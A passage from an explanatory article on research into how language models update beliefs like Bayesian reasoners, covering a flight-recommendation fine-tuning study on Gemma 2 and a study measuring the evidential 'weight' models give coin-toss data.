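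Caution alone is unlikely to explain the forecasting results, though. A model that moved away from an overcautious start should become more accurate, but combinations with scores further from zero tended to produce worse forecasts. He and colleagues did not establish this link for decisions about papers, and could not check it for opinions, which had no correct answers. They also tested only how models reason with the information they already have, not how they respond to new outside evidence, and did not systematically study models trained to reason at length.

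### Teaching a model to imitate a Bayesian

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examine models that do receive new evidence. A model recommends one of three flights to a user, then learns which one the user preferred. Over five rounds, it can work out how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. The researchers compared two copies of Gemma 2, a small Google model. One had learned from the flights that users chose, and the other from the recommendations of a Bayesian program, which were sometimes wrong because the program did not yet know enough about the user.

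The copy trained on the Bayesian program's guesses agreed with that program 84% of the time, and the copy trained on the correct answers agreed 69% of the time. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since only the first copy had learned to imitate the program. The researchers therefore also used simple statistical tools to read each copy's beliefs about the user from its internal activity, then let the Bayesian program choose flights using those beliefs. Agreement rose from 84% to 86% for the first copy and from 69% to 78% for the second, so the second copy had not been making full use of its information about the user, rather like Wu's second machine.

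The researchers then replaced the model's internal representation of the user's preferences with a different one. If a model bases its choice on that representation, its recommendation should change when the new preferences favour another flight, and otherwise stay the same. The copy trained on the Bayesian program got this right 77% of the time, and the other copy 52%, where guessing scores about 50%. Giving the second copy the first one's beliefs raised its score only to 61%, so better beliefs alone did not close the gap.

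Two other small models showed a similar pattern, but all the results come from this one task. The possible preferences are fixed in advance, with five levels for each of four features, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would think of a preference outside the list, such as loyalty to one airline. Tsvilodub and colleagues also leave open how the model forms its beliefs.

### The same estimate with different evidence behind it

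Two people can give the same probability and still respond differently to new evidence. If Ana has seen 70 heads in 100 tosses and someone else has seen 700 in 1,000, new tosses would move Ana's estimate of the coin's bias more. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the estimate a belief's *content*. They define its *weight* as the number of observations it counts for. To measure weight, they gave a model some evidence about a coin, showed it new tosses and compared how much the old and new evidence affected its answer. For an ideal Bayesian, a belief based on 64 tosses has a weight of 64.

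They tested nine models with 8 billion to 397 billion public parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model saw the same 64 tosses either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails, which should make no difference. Depending on the model and the wording of the question, the list had a weight of 20 to 53, and the count had a weight of 9 to 151.

Suppose a coin lands heads in 48 of its first 64 tosses and then in 4 of the next 16. Someone who began with a uniform prior, as Ana did, should lower their estimate from 74% to 65%. If they gave the first 64 tosses a weight of only 9, their estimate would fall to about 44%. If they gave them a weight of 151, it would fall only to about 70%, which is the kind of conservatism Edwards found. Qwen3.8-27B, asked the same question in two formats, gave the earlier tosses a weight of 38 when they were listed and 151 when they were summarized,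 so it was too easily moved with the list and too conservative with the summary.

The largest models came no closer to the correct weight than the smallest. Writing out the reasoning helped three of the models. When they first wrote down the old counts and added the new ones, they gave the 64 tosses a weight between 58 and 67 in either format. If a model miscounted, it updated from the wrong total. Li, Wu and colleagues think that these models do not keep track of how much evidence supports an answer and have to recover it by rereading the text.

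Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both formats a weight near 64. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list. The researchers could see only these three models' replies, so they could not tell whether the weight came from the answer itself or from earlier computation. All the experiments concerned the bias of a coin and did not cover beliefs that a model acquires through further training or looking something up.
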